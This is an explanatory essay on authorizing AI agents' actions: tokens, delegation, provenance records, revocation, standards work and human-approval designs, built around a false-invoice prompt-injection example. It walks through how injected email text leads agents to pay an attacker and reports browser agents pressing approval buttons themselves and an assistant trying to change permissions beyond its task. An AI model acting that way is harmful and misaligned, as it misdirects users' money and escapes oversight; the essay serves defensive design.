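In Hossen's experiment, the server received each task envelope directly from the researcher. Ana's bank has no such source, so when her assistant requests a payment, the bank has to decide from the amount, the destination account and the credential. Standards bodies have spent years adding information to the credential, and several groups are now extending that work to agents. The bank could instead ask Ana.

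### What the credential contains

The simplest credential is an API key, a secret string that works for anyone who has it. OAuth replaces the key with an access token. Ana logs in at the bank and approves the assistant's access, and the bank issues a token with an expiry time and one or more scopes, such as permission to make payments. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope like "send email" doesn't specify the recipient, the content or the task.

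Two extensions from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, add more detail. Token exchange (RFC 8693) lets the assistant trade Ana's token for one that names both her and the assistant. The assistant's name goes in a field called "act", for "actor". If the assistant passes the job to another agent, a further exchange can nest one agent's name inside the other's. Rich authorization requests (RFC 9396) describe a single transaction in structured form, whereas a scope gives only a broad permission.

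Suppose the assistant wants to pay an invoice for 2,400 euros:

| Credential | What it adds to the payment request | Does it stop the false invoice? |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth access token | Ana's account allows payments until a certain time | No |
| Token exchange with a named actor | The same, and the assistant is acting for Ana | No |
| Rich authorization request | Ana approved 2,400 euros to this particular account | Only if she noticed the wrong account when approving |

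A rich authorization request protects Ana from changes made after she approves it. If another email then leads the assistant to change the account number, the payment no longer matches the token and the bank can refuse it. But the assistant drafts the request, so it may already contain the attacker's account number.

None of these credentials has a field for the sender of the invoice. As with the "speaks for" rules of the 1990s, a valid chain of tokens proves who granted the authority, but not whose words prompted this use of it. Tying the token to a cryptographic key would stop a thief from using a copy, but Ana's assistant has the key and could still use the token as the invoice instructs.

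Software could add a field listing the sources that influenced the request, but the bank would have to trust whatever filled it in. Surapani and colleagues warn about access decisions that rest on attributes "produced by the very model" they are supposed to control. The list would therefore have to come from a tracking system like FIDES, not from the assistant's own account of its reasons.

### A request that passes through several agents

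The origin of a request becomes harder to see as more agents are involved. Surapani and colleagues use two graphs to analyse their example, in which a request to summarise invoices ends in a payment. The authority graph records who holds which powers and who passed them on, while the information graph records where content came from and where it can go.

| Event | Authority graph | Information graph |
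|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a summary of the invoices | The main agent may read the inbox | The user's request enters its context |
| The main agent reads the malicious email | No change | The attacker's text enters its context |
| The main agent asks the finance agent to pay | The read-only limit is missing from the handover | The attacker's request reaches the finance agent |
| The finance agent calls the payment tool | The tool receives a valid credential | The tool receives no trace of the email |

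The inbox belongs in both graphs because the agent needs permission to read it and the attacker's text arrives through it. Surapani and colleagues argue that a check on a tool call should use the authority graph to find out which powers are available and the information graph to find out whether the content that led to the call is allowed to trigger their use. OAuth tokens and their extensions cover only parts of the authority graph and none of the information graph.

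Better tokens can fix the handover in this example. Delegation is attenuated if each agent passes on no more than it received, so that the rights *r* along the chain satisfy

r₀ ⊇ r₁ ⊇ … ⊇ rₙ

Some tokens enforce this. Anyone holding a macaroon, for example, can add restrictions to it, such as a time limit or a permitted recipient, but can't remove any. If the user had given the main agent a read-only token, the finance agent's token would have been read-only too.

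That wouldn't protect Ana, whose finance agent needs the right to pay. Attenuation also lets the delegating agent choose how much access to pass on, so a hijacked agent can hand over everything it has. And because attenuation restricts each agent's access separately, it doesn't control what an agent can work out by combining permitted sources. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that infers a relationship from someone's calendar, location and contacts, though none of them reveals it alone.

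### Assuming the model is hijacked

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, assume that an attacker controls everything the models in a system write, and ask whether an agent can exceed the authority that someone explicitly delegated to it. They consider four threats: an agent misusing legitimate authority, a thief using a stolen token, an injection that gets an agent extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent with more rights than its job needs.

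They examined the default settings of three agent frameworks and the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model to see whether the agent's unauthorized calls went through, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. The three frameworks had no built-in protection against any of the four threats, and MCP had partial protection against stolen tokens. Mellafe Zuvic had independently reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph.

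Dantuluri and Sundi's remedy is a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between the agents and their tools. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new token that is narrower, expires soon and works only for the receiving program. It also checks every tool call without using a model. In their tests, it blocked all four threats and 11 attacks on its own design, and it rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when the agents shared one ordinary token. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

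These numbers are less informative than they look. Valid tokens require a secret key, so random forgeries would almost never work, and 1.5 actions is the average size of the jobs in the simulation, which didn't use a language model. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker's code. The paper also rates MCP twice, and the two ratings differ on key rotation, revocation and audit.

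They define misused authority as an authorized agent doing something nobody intended. But the broker checks only whether a call falls within the delegated rights, so it can stop only misuse that exceeds those rights. If Ana delegates the right to pay any account, the broker allows the agent to pay the false invoice.

### A signed history

A record of each handover could at least help someone investigate afterwards. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a token called a Human Delegation Provenance record, which contains the identity of the person who authorized the work and a statement of what they authorized. Each agent then adds a signed entry about what it intends to do, and its signature also covers the earlier entries. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session's identifier can check the record offline, in under 2 milliseconds for a chain of ten entries.

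Dalugoda acknowledges that HDP records the limits of the authorization but leaves other software to enforce them, and that it doesn't judge whether an action is consistent with them. If an injection leads a legitimate agent to add a genuine entry that misdescribes its purpose, every signature is still valid. In Ana's case, the entry might read "paying this month's invoice", and the assistant would have no reason to think that was wrong.

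In the current version, the issuer's key signs all the entries, so a signature doesn't prove which agent took the step. Dalugoda claims that removing any entry makes the check fail, but a record missing only its last entry seems to pass, because no later signature covers that entry.

Even an imperfect record would improve on current practice. Dalugoda cites a survey of 30 deployed agent systems in which only one, ChatGPT Agent, cryptographically signed its requests.

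### Stopping work that has already started

Suppose Ana notices the false payment request an hour later and tries to stop it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs of success can mislead her:

| What Ana sees | What can still happen |
|---|---|
| The assistant confirms that it has cancelled the task | Another service finishes work that the assistant started there |
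| The assistant's program has closed | A scheduled job or another agent continues with its own credential |
| The bank has revoked the token | The bank makes a payment it had already accepted, or another program uses a token derived from the first |

MCP's rules for long-running tasks treat cancellation as a request. Zhu and Wang think this is right, because it may already be too late to stop remote work. But it means that an acknowledgement of the request doesn't prove the work has stopped.

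A payment agent working for Ana might also be working for her colleague under separate permission, so shutting down every agent involved would go too far. Zhu and Wang's protocol instead tracks which work depends on Ana's grant. It withdraws the grant at a recorded moment, has each service block further actions that rely on the grant, and accounts for messages still travelling between services. The protocol reports the result as "stopped", "not stopped" or "unknown", and never counts a timeout as "stopped".

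In their tests, which used no real services, an already scheduled action still went through after the grant was withdrawn centrally. Adding a block at the service stopped it. The protocol can't return a positive result for a service that offers no way to check or block pending work, and it doesn't reverse payments already sent.

### MCP, the IETF and NIST

The 28 July 2026 version of MCP's authorization rules treats each tool server as an OAuth service. According to Dantuluri and Sundi, the rules tie every token to one server, so a token for Ana's calendar doesn't work at her bank. The rules don't require agents to narrow permissions when they delegate, or to pass on a record of the delegation.

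Many servers don't even follow the rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study of 7,973 live remote MCP servers in which over 40% exposed tools with no authentication. The study's researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

Much of the IETF's work on agents is still in draft. HDP was an individual submission in March 2026, meaning no working group had adopted it. Surapani and colleagues describe another draft, AIMS, which treats agents as programs with delegated authority and emphasises that systems must preserve the user's context for authorization and audit. OAuth 2.1, the version that MCP builds on, is also still a draft.

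The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The project is meant to produce a practical guide based on commercially available technology, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. In its call for comments, NIST (2026) also asked about controls against prompt injection.

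The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has published a summary of them, but the project's scope is still undecided. The project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), still lists the project as soliciting comments. In a post based on the responses, NIST says that identity systems have had many of the problems for decades.

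Common standards matter here because Ana's company can't solve the problem alone. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) conclude that controls move out of a company's reach as its agents start dealing with other organisations. Ana's company can configure its assistant to send a detailed record with each payment, but can't make the bank read the record.

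### When approval adds evidence

Asking Ana could give the bank information that no token contains, but only if the approval is really hers and really about this payment.

First, the user has to see the exact action. If the assistant writes the approval prompt, it may ask "Pay this month's invoices?" and leave out that one account number has changed. An attacker or an ordinary bad summary could cause this. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the operation, its destination and argument values, the kinds of data involved, and the sources that influenced the request. They also want the user to be able to edit or narrow the action, since a choice between "allow" and "deny" gives her little control.

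The prompt must also reach Ana through a channel that the agent can't write to or operate. Hossen's browser agents pressed the approval button themselves. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a column by the product manager Vivek Vuppala, proposes that risky actions require something an agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap or a biometric check. He thinks a signed-in session may be enough for routine requests. That seems too lenient for an agent working in the user's own browser, where it can use the session too.

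Finally, the approval must cover only what Ana saw. In Vuppala's example, an employee, Emily, asks an assistant to get her viewing access to a dashboard. Her confirmation lets the assistant submit one request, for one dashboard and one level of access, and expires if unused. The receiving system compares the submission with the record of what she confirmed, and a different dashboard needs a new confirmation. A "don't ask again" box would remove this limit by approving requests she hasn't seen.

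Vuppala's advice comes from a test of an assistant whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to change the permissions directly, although nobody had attacked it. In Vuppala's design, the application refuses such a call whatever prompted it, because the assistant's credential can only check access. A separate service makes the changes after an approver agrees.

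An approval that meets all these conditions proves what Ana decided, but she can still be wrong. Few people know their suppliers' account numbers by heart, so she could look at the attacker's number and approve it in good faith. She would be more likely to catch the error if the screen showed that the number came from an email and differs from the one in the company's records. Then she would know to phone the supplier before approving it.

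### AID-Guard

Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, designed a system around approvals of this kind. They also worried about what could happen after the user approves. An agent could swap the attachment on an approved email just before it goes out. Or the mail service could send the email but lose the confirmation, so the agent sends it again under the same approval.

For one of Ana's payments, AID-Guard would work roughly like this:

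1. A model may draft the payment, but the draft has no authority.
2. A separate review screen shows Ana every field that matters, and she signs the payment with a key registered for this purpose.
3. When the agent requests the payment, software outside the model compares the request with what she signed. If they match, it reserves one use of her approval and issues a single-use permission.
4. The component that holds the bank credential checks the request again immediately before sending it.
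5. If the bank's reply gets lost, the approval stays reserved. The system allows a replacement payment only with proof that the original didn't go through and no longer can.

This design still works if an attacker completely controls the model. However, Ana has to trust the review screen, the signing key, the software that compares requests, the database of approvals and its clock, and the component with the bank credential. For step 5, the bank also has to recognise repeated requests and be able to cancel a request permanently. Every route to the bank has to go through AID-Guard, which can't discover routes that an administrator forgot to list. The shared storage in Cline's case, for example, would have been easy to overlook.

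In their most demanding test, Tong and colleagues submitted 44 attacks directly, as though the attacker had taken over the agent. All 44 succeeded without protection, but AID-Guard blocked every one and allowed 44 matching legitimate requests. In 210 trials with the test version of the payments service Stripe, every result matched their prediction.

The cost was high on ordinary AgentDojo tasks:

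| Model | Tasks completed without AID-Guard | Tasks completed with AID-Guard | Successful attacks without AID-Guard | Successful attacks with AID-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41 of 48 | 20 of 48 | 1 of 144 | 0 of 144 |
| Qwen3 Max | 42 of 48 | 25 of 48 | 7 of 144 | 0 of 144 |

Most of the additional failures occurred because the agent used an approved tool with values that didn't exactly match the approved ones. In a separate run, a looser form of approval, which specified types of values and allowed three uses, raised the number of completed tasks from 12 to 22 for DeepSeek and from 17 to 26 for Qwen. Again, no attacks succeeded. The prototype is also slow, taking a median of 6.8 seconds per action, compared with 2.9 without the checks.

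In these tests, the researchers built the list of approved actions from the benchmark's own solutions instead of asking anyone to approve them, so they measured how well AID-Guard enforces a correct approval. If Ana approved the false invoice, AID-Guard would allow the payment to the attacker and only prevent it from being repeated.

### How often should the agent ask?

Surapani and colleagues say that too many prompts lead to mechanical approval, and Reid and colleagues list overloaded human oversight among the risks of multi-agent systems. The concern is reasonable, but neither source shows how large the effect is. The tests of Progent and Prudentia don't show this either, because the researchers assumed how the user would respond.

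A high approval rate wouldn't prove that users were careless, because if 99% of requests are genuine, a careful user approves 99% of them. A more useful measure is the share of false requests that users approve. Researchers could plant altered account numbers among real ones to measure that share and how it changes with the number of prompts.

The answer affects whether Ana should approve every action or only the consequential ones. Suppose a false payment request worth *h* reaches her with probability *p* in a given month, and she misses a fraction m(n) of false requests when she sees *n* prompts. Her expected loss is

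p × h × m(n)

As an invented example, suppose *p* is 10% and *h* is 10,000 euros. If she approves only payments, she might see 40 prompts a month and miss one false request in five, so her expected loss would be 200 euros a month. If she also has to approve every search and every opened file, she might see 440 prompts and miss half of the false requests, which would raise her expected loss to 500 euros. The 400 extra prompts would be worthwhile only if they prevented more than 300 euros of other harm a month. If they didn't make her less careful, they would only take up her time.

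Captain Compliance's *NIST’s Warning on Agentic AI*, a vendor's blog post, recommends keeping human approval for rare, high-impact steps. Surapani and colleagues similarly suggest narrow tokens and logging for low-risk reading, checks by the service for medium-risk actions, and the user's approval for payments, deletions, outside messages and changes to permissions. They would also prohibit some actions outright, even when the risk score is low.

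It is hard to decide which actions are consequential enough to need the user's approval. EchoLeak sent data out of a company through a displayed answer, even though displaying an answer looks harmless. Actions that are routine on their own can also leak data when combined, as with the lethal trifecta. The rule for when to ask must therefore depend on what the agent has already read. It must also run outside the model, because an injection could otherwise make the model skip the approval request.

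Ana would do better to approve only consequential actions, and even most payments may not need a prompt. If the account matches the company's records and the amount is within the supplier's budget, ordinary software can let the payment through. She would then get a prompt only for new accounts, changed accounts and unusual amounts. In most months she might get two or three prompts, few enough for her to phone each supplier.
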